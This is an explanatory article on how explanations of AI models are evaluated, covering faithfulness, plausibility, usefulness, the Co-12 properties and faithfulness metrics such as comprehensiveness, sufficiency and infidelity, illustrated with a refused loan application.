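# How to judge explanations of AI models, from classifiers to generative systems

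## What is an explanation of an AI model's output, and what does it mean to evaluate one?

An explanation of an AI model is an account, in terms a person can follow, of how the model works or why it gave a particular output. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define the word broadly to cover a model's reasoning, inner workings and outward behaviour. The field that produces these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It exists because the best-performing models are mostly too large for anyone to read. Each output depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, and hardly any of them means anything by itself.

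Some systems, such as postal-code sorters, don't need explaining. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that explanations are needed where people cannot specify in advance everything they want from a system. For example, a lender may want a fair model but be unable to list every way a model can be unfair, so somebody has to examine the reasons behind its decisions. That only works if the explanation gives the model's real reasons. Evaluating an explanation means checking it against one or more standards, such as whether it is true to the model, whether people find it convincing, or whether it helps them do something.

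### Classifiers and language models

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. A loan classifier takes facts about an applicant, such as income, amount requested and credit history, and returns a probability that the applicant will default. The lender refuses anyone whose probability is above some cut-off. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the outcomes of past loans as closely as possible, so nobody writes the rule that connects the facts to the probability.

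A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, continues a text by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picking one and adding it to the text. Such a model can also do a classifier's job if someone writes the application into its prompt. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, tried this with about 396,000 records from the lending platform LendingClub. They trained a conventional classifier, LightGBM, on 21 facts per loan, and gave the same facts to three small language models that had not been trained on the task. LightGBM was better at ranking repaid loans above defaulted ones. It did so for 73% of random pairs, compared with 61% to 67% for the language models. But the language models could also write a reason alongside the score, which LightGBM cannot do.

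### One refused loan, five forms of explanation

The example here is a loan application from *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026). The applicant is 34, rents, earns $92,000 a year, has no earlier default on file and wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The paper's model combines five classifiers trained on public loan data, and it estimates a 94% probability of default. The cut-off is about 36%, so a lender using the model would refuse the loan.

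A **feature attribution** gives each part of the input a number for its influence on the output. Pratama and Tseng averaged the scores from two common methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP starts from typical applicants, swaps in this applicant's values one at a time in many orders, and averages how far each swap moves the prediction. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The loan amount had a combined score of +0.33, by far the largest push towards default. Renting also raised the predicted risk. The venture purpose (−0.07), income (−0.06) and age (−0.01) lowered it slightly.

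A **rationale** drops the numbers and keeps only the inputs that form the basis of the output. In the loan example, it might be "amount requested, rents". If the applicant had written a letter, it would be a few highlighted words. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, groups attributions and rationales as highlight explanations, and notes that highlighting single items misses their combinations. For example, a loan of $92,000 is large for someone who earns $92,000, but a list of separate items does not show how the loan relates to the income.

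A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Their definition holds every other variable constant, and ideally the change is as small as possible. A developer can find one without looking inside the model, by running it on changed versions of the application, called counterfactual inputs, until the decision flips. For the $92,000 applicant, the result might be "had you asked for $30,000, the answer would have been yes" (an invented figure). Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. *Counterfactual Explanations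 and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the advice holds only if the lender is still using the same model when the applicant comes back.

A **self-explanation** is text that a language model generates to explain its own answer. AlMarri and colleagues obtained theirs by asking for a repayment probability and a brief explanation in the same reply. The model generates the explanation by the same token-by-token process as the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that the model therefore has no separate access to the computation it is supposed to describe.

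A **reasoning trace**, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer. In the loan example, the model might compare the amount with the income, note the clean record, and arrive at a probability. In Sun's notation, the model draws a trace r from p(r | x), where x is the input, and then draws the answer y from p(y | x, r). The trace can influence the answer because the model has already written it, but it may not have done so. An explanation z that the model writes after the answer comes from p(z | x, y) and cannot have influenced that answer. (Self-explanations can come before, after or together with the answer.) Researchers introduced traces to make models more accurate on multi-step problems, not to explain the models.

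All five of these are local explanations, meaning that each concerns one output. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example "this model relies mostly on the loan grade". Doshi-Velez and Kim match local explanations to someone who needs a justification for one decision, and global ones to someone looking for bias or scientific patterns. Inferring one from the other is risky. When Pratama and Tseng computed attributions for 100 applications, income pushed the output in its more common direction in only 53 of them, so a general statement about the direction of income's effect in their model would be wrong for nearly half the applicants.

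AlMarri and colleagues asked three language models, without showing them any application, whether high-level features such as the ratio of debt to income help or hurt an applicant. All three answered that this ratio hurts. But the SHAP scores for one of them, Gemma-2-9B, showed that at high ratios more debt raised its estimate of repayment. This is decent but inconclusive evidence that what a model writes about debt can differ from how debt affects its outputs. The question was about loans in general, which a model can answer from textbook knowledge, and the SHAP scores were rough, with four random orderings of the features for each of 250 loans.

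### Faithful, plausible, useful

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what caused the model's output. *Plausibility* is how convincing or reasonable the explanation seems to people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating the two and urged them to test each separately. *Usefulness*, which Sun calls utility, is how much the explanation improves someone's ability to do things such as predict the model's behavior, catch its errors or make good decisions.

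The $92,000 loan shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Pratama and Tseng gave the strongest attributions, with their directions, to Phi-2, a small language model, and asked it to write a few sentences for a loan officer. This was not a self-explanation, since Phi-2 had no part in the decision. Its text was fluent, but it left out the loan amount. It also listed age, income, home ownership and the venture as reasons for the high risk, when the attributions showed age, income and the venture lowering it. Pratama and Tseng suspect that Phi-2 relied more on its general associations about credit, in which young borrowers and ventures are risky, than on the numbers in the prompt.

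The audit covered a single case, so it shows that this failure happens but not how often. Phi-2 is also very small by current standards, with 2.7 billion parameters. Larger models seem to explain their own outputs better, at least up to a point. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed edits meant to change their own predictions, and the share of edits that succeeded rose 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations help other models predict what a model will do, but finds no clear trend with size among proprietary models. In the loan case, SHAP and LIME also shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them quite differently, so the audit compared Phi-2's text with an approximation of the model, not with the model itself.

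An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. If a lender wrote, "We refused you because you typed your name and address without capital letters," most people would take it for a bug or an insult, but it could be true. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that shipped goods before taking payment. Customers who typed only in lower case were more than twice as likely to default as those who used capitals. Customers who mistyped their email address defaulted 5.09% of the time, against 0.94% overall. Ten such traces, including the type of device and the hour of the purchase, predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau's score did. There would be good statistical grounds for a model trained on these data to use capital letters, even though a faithful explanation of it would sound absurd.

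An explanation can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented case. Their imaginary system highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. In lending, the loan officer would see "income" or "existing debts" next to the good decisions and "application reference number" next to the bad ones. She would make better decisions by overriding the model whenever the explanation looks silly, even though the highlighted items had nothing to do with the model's output. The case is extreme, but any correlation between sensible-looking explanations and correct predictions will help users to some degree. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that an explanation helping users perform better is no evidence that it is faithful.

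An explanation can also be faithful but unhelpful. "Your credit score was too low" may be accurate and still leave the applicant with no idea what to do about it. "Had you been ten years older, we would have approved the loan" is even less helpful, because applicants can't change their age.

An explanation's faithfulness also does not depend on whether the prediction was correct. Suppose the $92,000 applicant borrows elsewhere and repays in full. The model was wrong about this person, but "the amount requested drove the refusal" is still just as faithful. A correct prediction can also come with a made-up reason. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject scoring faithfulness against reasons that people have written down as the right ones, which describe what the model should have done. They also reject asking people directly whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who knew the model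 well enough to answer would not need the explanation.

### What a strange explanation can mean

A loan officer who sees "typed in lower case" as the reason for a refusal will want to know what has gone wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, illustrate the difficulty with a model that labels a photograph as a bird and a heat map of the regions that supposedly decided the label. The model's logic may be valid or flawed, and the explanation may be faithful or unfaithful, which makes four combinations. Looking at the map does not settle which one has occurred. The lower-case refusal is compatible with all four:

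| | Explanation is faithful | Explanation is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's logic is valid** | The model uses typing style, and typing style does predict default. Only the officer's expectations are off. | The model uses income and debts. The explanation method picked out typing style by mistake. |
| **Model's logic is flawed** | The model uses typing style because of an accident in its training data. | The model uses some other accident in the data, and the explanation method missed it. |

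The officer's next step depends on the cell. A flawed model needs retraining, and an unfaithful explanation method needs replacing. In the top left cell, nothing needs fixing, though the lender may still decide not to judge people by their use of capital letters. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that people may lose trust in a model that works or, more seriously, gain trust in one that doesn't. The same doubt applies to an explanation that looks sensible, but people are less likely to raise it. For example, the officer is unlikely to investigate a flawed model if an unfaithful explanation cites income and debts.

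### Three levels of evaluation

If inspecting explanations is not enough to judge them, they need to be tested. Doshi-Velez and Kim sort these tests into three levels by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users as they do their real work. Loan officers might decide applications with and without it, or lawyers might use it to look for discrimination in a lender's decisions, while researchers measure whether it helps them find more errors or more bias. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help with the same task. Such studies require the most expert time and the most careful design. They give direct evidence of whether the explanation is useful for the task and users studied.

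*Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people instead of experts, and a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Participants may pick the better of two explanations, which measures plausibility. They may see an explanation and an input and try to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Or they may also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Recruiting is cheaper and researchers control more of the conditions, but it is an open question whether results from volunteers making simplified loan decisions carry over to a bank.

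*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. A program computes a proxy for quality, such as the length of the explanation or the change in the output after deleting the inputs that the explanation marks as important. Pratama and Tseng's audit of the loan text, for example, checks that every factor in the text was in the prompt, that each direction matches the attributions, and that the largest factor appears. These checks take microseconds and would have blocked the Phi-2 text, but passing them would not show that the text helps a loan officer make better decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider automated measures most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the type of explanation. For faithfulness, though, Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that human opinion cannot measure it gives a reason besides cost to prefer automated measures.

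Researchers have strongly favoured the evaluations that take the least time and effort. Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods at major conferences. One in three relied only on hand-picked examples as evidence, and one in five ran a test with users. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), application-grounded studies were rare in language processing because they take so long and each applies to only one use. Automated measures have meanwhile multiplied. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 relevant publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups.

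When Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote, researchers did not yet know which of these measures predict success in which real tasks. They proposed building a large grid with tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and the result of a real-world trial in each cell. Patterns in the grid would then show which tasks have similar needs and which simpler tests can substitute for more demanding ones. The obstacle, as they acknowledged, is that each cell requires an application-grounded study.

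## Which properties should a good explanation have?

Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness do not cover everything that can go wrong with an explanation. A method might give the refused applicant different reasons on different days, or return a list of factors too long to read. Researchers have therefore proposed longer lists of desirable properties. The best known is Co-12, by Nauta and colleagues, which has twelve properties whose names all begin with "Co".

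### The twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues collected the properties from earlier conceptual work and merged those that differed mainly in name. Six concern the content of an explanation, three its presentation, and three the person who receives it. The examples below are invented and refer to the $92,000 loan.

| Group | Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Truth to the model | It cites the loan amount, and the amount did drive the score. |
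| | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | It cites renting too, because renting also raised the score. |
| | Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Two runs on this application rank the factors in the same order. |
| | Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Someone who earns $92,100 and is otherwise identical gets nearly the same explanation. |
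| | Contrastivity | Comparison with another outcome | It covers why the model refused the loan instead of approving it. |
| | Covariate complexity | Understandable factors, simply combined | It refers to "loan compared with income", not "input component 7". |
| Presentation | Compactness | Brevity | It lists three factors, not thirty. |
| | Composition | Format and organisation | A chart sorted by size of effect replaces a paragraph of numbers. |
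| | Confidence | Information about probability | It includes the 94% probability of default. |
| User | Context | Relevance to the user's needs | The applicant reads about things an applicant can change. |
| | Coherence | Agreement with prior knowledge | It treats a very large loan as risky, as a loan officer would. |
| | Controllability | Room for the user to interact | The officer can lower the amount and see a new explanation. |

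Correctness means the same thing as faithfulness, and coherence means the same thing as plausibility. Usefulness is not listed separately, though context is similar. Completeness has two parts. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's internal working the explanation describes, so printing every parameter would achieve it in full. Output-completeness is whether the explanation is enough to account for the output. Confidence includes how likely the explanation itself is to be right, but researchers disagree about whether to tell people this, because people are bad at estimating probabilities.

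Nauta and colleagues then used the list to check what researchers had been measuring. They searched paper titles from twelve computer-science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and collected 606 papers. Screening left 361, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. A third of the 312 evaluated their method only with hand-picked examples. About a fifth ran user studies, and fewer than a quarter of those recruited domain experts, or about one in twenty of the 312.

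Most of the papers, 181, measured at least one property with numbers. Of these, 73 measured one, 56 measured two, and only three measured more than four. Papers that measured a single property often measured coherence, so a good score in such a paper may show only that the method's explanations seemed reasonable.

Those papers predate today's language models, but researchers still improvise. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026) reviewed 45 primary studies and 18 earlier reviews of explanation for generative models, and found fragmented terminology and no standard framework for evaluation.

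### Seven criteria and a ranking

Dembinsky and colleagues proposed a shorter list of seven criteria, keeping only properties that a program could in principle measure without asking anyone. Two of them, *parsimony* (brevity) and *plausibility* (agreement with human expectations), concern the reader. The other five are technical. *Fidelity* is faithfulness to the model's reasoning, and *continuity* and *consistency* mean roughly what they mean in Co-12. *Coverage* means that the method can supply an explanation for every input or output, and *efficiency* means that it runs quickly and works on many kinds of model.

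Four of the twelve properties do not belong in this list. Controllability and composition describe how someone presents an explanation, and context depends too much on the individual user. They argue that a statement of confidence is extra information that would itself need evaluating.

Dembinsky and colleagues also merged correctness and completeness into fidelity. Suppose a model relied on the loan amount and on whether the applicant rents. An explanation that lists only the amount is correct but incomplete, and one that lists the amount, renting and age is complete but partly incorrect. They argue that both misrepresent the model, and that in practice researchers can hardly test one property without the other. But a developer can't tell from a single fidelity score whether the explanation left something out or included something false, and would fix those two faults differently.

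A worthless explanation can easily satisfy any single criterion. A heat map that highlights the whole photograph is complete, and a method that returns the same concept for every input is perfectly consistent, continuous and brief. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore rank the criteria loosely: fidelity is the foundation, followed by consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility, with coverage and efficiency as a bonus. They expect the weights to change with the application.

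### Properties as preconditions

In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) treat some properties as preconditions for others, using educational software as an illustration. In their scheme, an explanation is useful only if it is both faithful and intelligible to its users. It must be stable (their word for continuity) to be faithful, and plausible to be intelligible.

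These links are sensible as rules of thumb, but three of the four have counterexamples. One is the link from stability to faithfulness. Pinto and Paquette concede that a highly overfitted model, one that has learned the noise in its training data, could have faithful but unstable explanations. The same can happen with ordinary models. Suppose a decision tree refuses applicants for their debts if they earn less than $50,000, and for renting otherwise. Two applicants who earn $49,900 and $50,100 may get the same answer for different reasons, so a faithful explanation has to change abruptly between them. Instability is still grounds for suspicion, but a smooth explanation is also suspect if the model itself isn't smooth.

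The link from plausibility to intelligibility is weaker still. Anyone can understand "we refused you because you typed in lower case", however absurd it sounds. For the case study in the same paper, Pinto and Paquette designed a questionnaire about a neural network that detects students gaming a tutoring program (getting through it without learning). Participants see grids of features labelled only v01 to v24 and predict whether the network will flag the student. They can succeed by matching patterns without knowing what any feature means, so their success doesn't depend on plausibility. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge this and treat such success as evidence of surface understanding only. That is fair, but then "intelligible" can mean either following how the model works or making sense of why it would work that way.

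Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose highlights are not faithful at all but are still useful, because users can take silly-looking highlights as a sign of an error. Pinto and Paquette require a high level of faithfulness, but not perfect faithfulness.

### Same words, different meanings

The three schemes agree that an explanation should be true to the model, similar for similar inputs, and reasonable to the people who read it. Co-12 and the seven criteria add that it should be short. But the agreement is easy to overestimate because researchers use the same words for different things.

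The most confusing term is "fidelity", because two papers that report high fidelity may have measured quite different things. Suppose a lender trains a small decision tree to copy its neural network, and the two agree on 95 of 100 applications. Nauta and colleagues would call that 95% fidelity, but they stress that it is not correctness, since the tree may reach the same answers in a different way. They cite a proof that for any classifier, someone can construct a second one with the same outputs on all the data but arbitrarily different heat maps. Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean that an explanation is true to the model's reasoning. So does Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, who treats fidelity, faithfulness and reliability as synonyms.

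Researchers disagree about what "consistency" should require. Dembinsky and colleagues require only that repeated runs on the same input give the same explanation. Nauta and colleagues also require that methods which observe only inputs and outputs give the same explanations for two models whose outputs are always the same. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this because two models can reach the same output for different reasons. They are right if the aim is to learn what happened inside a particular model, but the requirement is reasonable if the aim is to describe how the model behaves from outside.

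"Coverage" can mean that every input gets an explanation or, in Schneider's usage, that an explanation contains every relevant factor. Schneider also equates plausibility with understandability, while Pinto and Paquette distinguish the two.

### Additions for generative models

Most of these criteria were developed for classifiers, and some fit generative models badly. *Explainable Generative AI* points out that the same prompt can produce different outputs, because the model samples each output from a range of possibilities. The consistency criterion, that identical inputs should have identical explanations, can then fail for a good reason. If a chatbot recommends approving a loan in one run and refusing it in the next, the two explanations should differ. A workable version of consistency would compare explanations only when both the prompt and the output are the same.

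A generator's output also leaves more to explain than a classifier's. According to Schneider, a generator makes a decision for every aspect of a text or image, while a yes-or-no classifier makes only one. Someone who receives a generated letter might ask about its tone, its length or a single claim in it, and no explanation of readable length could cover all of that.

Nejadgholi, Omidyeganeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations*, adapted Co-12 to explanations that a language model writes on request after a decision. They ended up with fifteen properties:

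- *Covariate complexity* became *comprehensibility*.
- *Context* split into *personalization*, which is fit to the reader's situation, and *actionability*, which is help in deciding what to do next.
- *Translucence* is new. A translucent explanation acknowledges its own limits or mentions alternatives, for example by adding "this covers only the facts on the form".
- *Novelty* is new as well. It means that the reader learns something not already obvious, such as how rarely people borrow a full year's income.

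The changes came from discussions among researchers, model developers, a technical manager and an organisational decision-maker. They reflect what experienced people want. Nejadgholi and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether explanations with these properties work better.

Novelty looks like the riskiest of the fifteen. The new information comes from what the language model absorbed in pretraining, so it may be true of loans in general and have nothing to do with this refusal. Pratama and Tseng suspected something similar when Phi-2 blamed the applicant's age. (In some older lists, "novelty" means that an input is unlike the training data, which is a fact about the input and not a virtue of the explanation.)

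The taxonomy's worked example uses GPT-4o to explain anomalies in drone photographs. The prompt requires a yes-or-no verdict, descriptions of normal behaviour and any deviation from it, and a confidence level of high or low. Given a photograph of a bus stopped across a roundabout, the model described how traffic normally circulates and how the bus was blocking it, and marked its confidence as high. The result is clear and well organised, but it also shows how easily a prompt can make an explanation appear to have a property. The example doesn't test whether the model is right more often when it writes "high" than when it writes "low".

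Schneider adds properties that concern the system around an explanation as much as the explanation itself. *Verifiability* means that the explanation helps someone check the output, ideally with little effort, for example by citing the passage behind each claim in a summary. *Lineage* is a record of whose data and which models contributed to the output, which matters when several companies have worked on one product. *Interactivity and personalization* let users choose what they want explained, while *dynamic explanations* make that choice automatically, for instance by covering only the most surprising features of an image. An explanation should also convey *uncertainty*. Finally, it should meet the same *alignment criteria* as any other output by being helpful, honest and harmless, because an explanation can be offensive even when the answer is not.

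The last two items are *cost* and *security*. Cost includes the expense of building explanations and the risk that a competitor will train its own model on them. Security can conflict with other properties on the list. In a study of price negotiations that Schneider describes, buyers asked a language model what criteria it used for its decisions, then used the answers to get better deals at the expense of whoever the model was bargaining for. In a setting like this, an explanation becomes less secure as it becomes more correct and complete.

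### The case for actionability

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that researchers should evaluate self-explanations for actionability as well as for plausibility and faithfulness. They define actionability as the capacity to help people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. They call it "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it", because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation and even a faithful one may be too technical to act on.

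The paper also recommends that people treat self-explanations as arguments to assess, not as accounts of how the model reached its answer. This is in tension with the demand for faithfulness. If a model lists the clinical evidence for and against a diagnosis, a doctor can check that evidence against the patient, and it hardly matters whether the same evidence drove the model's output. But if a refused applicant spends a year raising their income because the explanation cited income, the effort is wasted if income played no part in the refusal. An actionable explanation seems to need more faithfulness when the person is responding to the model, as the applicant is, than when they are responding to facts about the world, as the doctor is.

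### Compactness against completeness

Nauta and colleagues do not expect any method to score well on all twelve properties and ask developers to justify their trade-offs. Completeness and compactness conflict most directly.

A hypothetical lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 36%. The average predicted risk is 20%, and one applicant's is 40%. SHAP scores add up to the difference between these predictions, here 20 percentage points. The loan amount contributes 9 points, renting 5, and twelve minor factors half a point each.

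An explanation that names the amount and renting is easy to read and covers 70% of the difference. But 20 + 9 + 5 is 34%, which is below the cut-off. Based on those two factors alone, the lender should have approved the loan. To get past 36%, the explanation also needs five of the minor factors, for a total of seven. To be complete, it needs all fourteen.

The best length depends on the reader. Seven factors is the shortest list that accounts for the refusal, so someone contesting the decision needs at least that many. Someone who only wants to know what mattered most may be better off with two. Nauta and colleagues report a proposal to get the content right first and then simplify it separately, which at least makes the omissions deliberate. An interactive system could show two factors and supply the rest on request. Adding a short phrase such as "and twelve smaller factors" also helps,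 by making the explanation more translucent.

Correctness and comprehensibility conflict in a similar way when the model's actual reasoning is too complex for a lay reader. Nejadgholi and colleagues cite a study in which simpler explanations sped up decisions but increased over-reliance, so the simplest explanation isn't necessarily the best.

### Coherence against correctness

That sort of compromise is not possible when coherence conflicts with correctness. Nauta and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow is correct. If a second method highlighted the animal instead, its explanation would fit what people expect but misrepresent how the classifier works.

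A common automated test of coherence measures how much the highlighted region overlaps with a hand-drawn outline of the animal. The explanation that highlights the animal will score close to 100% and the one that highlights the snow close to zero, so the test ranks the false explanation above the true one. A developer who trusts this ranking will keep the faulty classifier and discard the tool that could have revealed the fault.

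Asking people instead of computing an overlap would probably not help. Nauta and colleagues report the criticism that user studies favour simple explanations close to what users expect, and penalise methods that reflect the network more closely. Highlighting some of the snow and some of the animal would not help either. Correctness and coherence need separate tests, with correctness tested first. Once a developer has good evidence that the snow explanation is correct, its low coherence is useful because it shows that the classifier has learned the wrong thing.

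### Which properties have accepted measures?

Nauta and colleagues found at least one quantitative measure for each of the twelve properties, but some of these are hardly methods. The simplest properties come closest to having accepted measures. In the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, 51 publications proposed some measure of an explanation's size and 34 proposed measuring how long it takes to compute. Checking coverage, or whether two runs agree, is also straightforward. Even these simple measures can be misleading, since a short sentence may be harder to follow than a long one.

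Researchers test continuity with a common procedure but no common scale. They alter an input slightly, check that the model's output has stayed the same, and compare the explanations for the two inputs. Some use rank correlation for the comparison, some use the overlap between the top few factors, and others use one of several other formulas.

There are many measures of fidelity and plausibility, but no standard. Of the 41 groups of measures that Dembinsky and colleagues identified, 18 directly target fidelity and 12 target plausibility. The group with the most publications, 119, compares explanations with a known right answer. When a human annotator supplied that answer, the score tends to reflect plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg objected. Dembinsky and colleagues add that few measures of any kind come with a threshold for what counts as good.

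The evidence on several other properties is thin. Nauta and colleagues found two papers that measured confidence information and two that measured controllability. Composition had one automated measure, which scores how realistic a generated image or text looks and is a poor measure of whether an explanation is clearly laid out. Context has a usable measure for counterfactual advice, in which researchers score how difficult each suggested change would be. Raising one's income by $5,000 gets a lower score than raising it by $50,000, and getting younger gets an infinite score.

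That cost measures actionability only in the narrow sense of advice a person could follow. For the broader sense, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose experiments that compare people's accuracy, speed, workload and harmful overrides with and without explanations, but they have not run any. Translucence, novelty and most of Schneider's additions still have little more than names and definitions. Nejadgholi and colleagues suggest using an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score the text, as a cheap first check of the subjective properties, but they caution that such judges also have limits.

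The shortage of measures is worst for explanations written in ordinary language. Dembinsky and colleagues found only two groups of measures that anyone had applied to them. One compares the text with a reference answer, and the other checks whether similar inputs produce similar text. They think fifteen more could be adapted. Their count is probably too low, since Herrewijnen and colleagues cite tests for such explanations from as early as 2023. Many of those tests alter the input and check whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider this unreliable for language models because removing a single comma can sometimes change the answer.

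## How can faithfulness be measured when the model's true reasons are unknown?

Researchers can't compare an explanation with the model's true reasons, so they test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the input (or sometimes the model) and checking whether the result fits the explanation. For example, if an attribution identifies one word as the main reason for a classifier's label on a film review, deleting that word should change the label. Such tests rely on assumptions about how a model's reasons affect its behaviour.

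### Three assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use when they wrote.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that is true, a method that gives different explanations for two models with identical predictions is unfaithful. However, two models can reach the same output for different reasons, an objection that Dembinsky and colleagues raised to a similar rule about consistency.

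The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Tests of continuity depend on this. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation within a small distance r of the input:

max-sensitivity = the maximum of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

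Φ(x) is the list of attribution scores for input x, and the double bars denote size. Lower values are better, although a method that returns the same scores for every input gets a perfect zero. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) adds another reason a faithful explanation can look unstable: the model can process two inputs differently even if they look alike to a person or are numerically close. Continuity is also hard to test on text, because a word such as "not" can't be changed by a tiny amount.

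The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Tests that delete the supposedly important parts depend on this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse it, and it often fails for ordinary language. In "not funny", for example, the effect of "not" depends on the word after it.

Each assumption fails in some cases, so a determined critic can find a counterexample to any explanation method. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this search for counterexamples unproductive, because an explanation simplifies the model and will always differ from it on some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that researchers can say when a method is faithful enough to be useful. The degree could vary by model and task. For example, a method might be adequate for film reviews but not for question answering.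 It could also vary by input, so that people could trust the explanations of some decisions and not others. Jacovi and Goldberg left the formal definition as a challenge for the field. The measures below produce graded scores, but there is no agreed threshold for "faithful enough".

### Deleting words and keeping words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the correct label. Agreement with those marks measures plausibility. For faithfulness they proposed two other scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label when it reads the whole input x, and let r be the words in the rationale:

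comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the model relied on the rationale, removing the rationale's words should lower its confidence, so a higher comprehensiveness score is better. If the rationale is enough for the prediction, keeping only those words should barely lower the confidence, so a lower sufficiency score is better, despite the name. Either score is negative when the model becomes more confident after losing part of the text.

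A classifier gives the invented review "The jokes are not funny and the plot is dull" a 0.90 probability of being negative. One explanation method returns "not" as the rationale and another returns "dull".

| Rationale | Probability without the word | Probability with only the word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 − 0.40 = **0.50** | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 |
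| "dull" | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.85 = **0.05** |

Comprehensiveness favours "not" because, without it, the review praises the jokes and the model leans towards "positive". Removing "dull" changes little, since the complaint about the jokes is still there. Sufficiency favours "dull" because it is a negative word even by itself, while "not" by itself has nothing to negate. Both results are valid because the two scores measure different kinds of importance, so a developer who reports only one score is in effect choosing which word counts as more important.

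Attributions score every word instead of picking a few, so DeYoung and colleagues treated the highest-scoring words as the rationale and averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They compared LIME, gradients (how much the output responds to a tiny change in each word's numerical representation), attention weights (numbers inside the network that control how much it draws on each word) and random scores. LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On film reviews it scored 0.187, against 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. Attention agreed best with the passages people had marked in those reviews, so it was more plausible than LIME but less faithful by this measure.

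LIME may have had an advantage, though, because it uses copies of a text with words removed, much like the inputs in the test. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their measures were the best available, and they called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

### Predicting the size of the change

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the ranking of the words. An attribution also gives amounts, and Yeh and colleagues test those with a measure called infidelity:

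infidelity = the average of (I·Φ(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here f is the model's score, and I is a change that the tester subtracts from the input. I·Φ(x) is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution, which is the fall in score that the attribution predicts. The part in square brackets is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the predicted and actual falls over many changes, so lower is better.

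For the film review, suppose that an attribution gives "not" a score of 0.50 and "dull" a score of 0.10, and that deleting either word alone lowers the probability of "negative" by exactly its score. Deleting both leaves "The jokes are funny and the plot is", and the attribution predicts a fall of 0.60. Suppose the probability actually falls by 0.80, from 0.90 to 0.10. The squared error is then 0.04, and infidelity, the average over the three deletions, is about 0.013. The best possible scores, about 0.57 for "not" and 0.17 for "dull", reduce it to about 0.004. No pair of scores can reduce it to zero, because the effect of deleting both words is not the sum of their separate effects.

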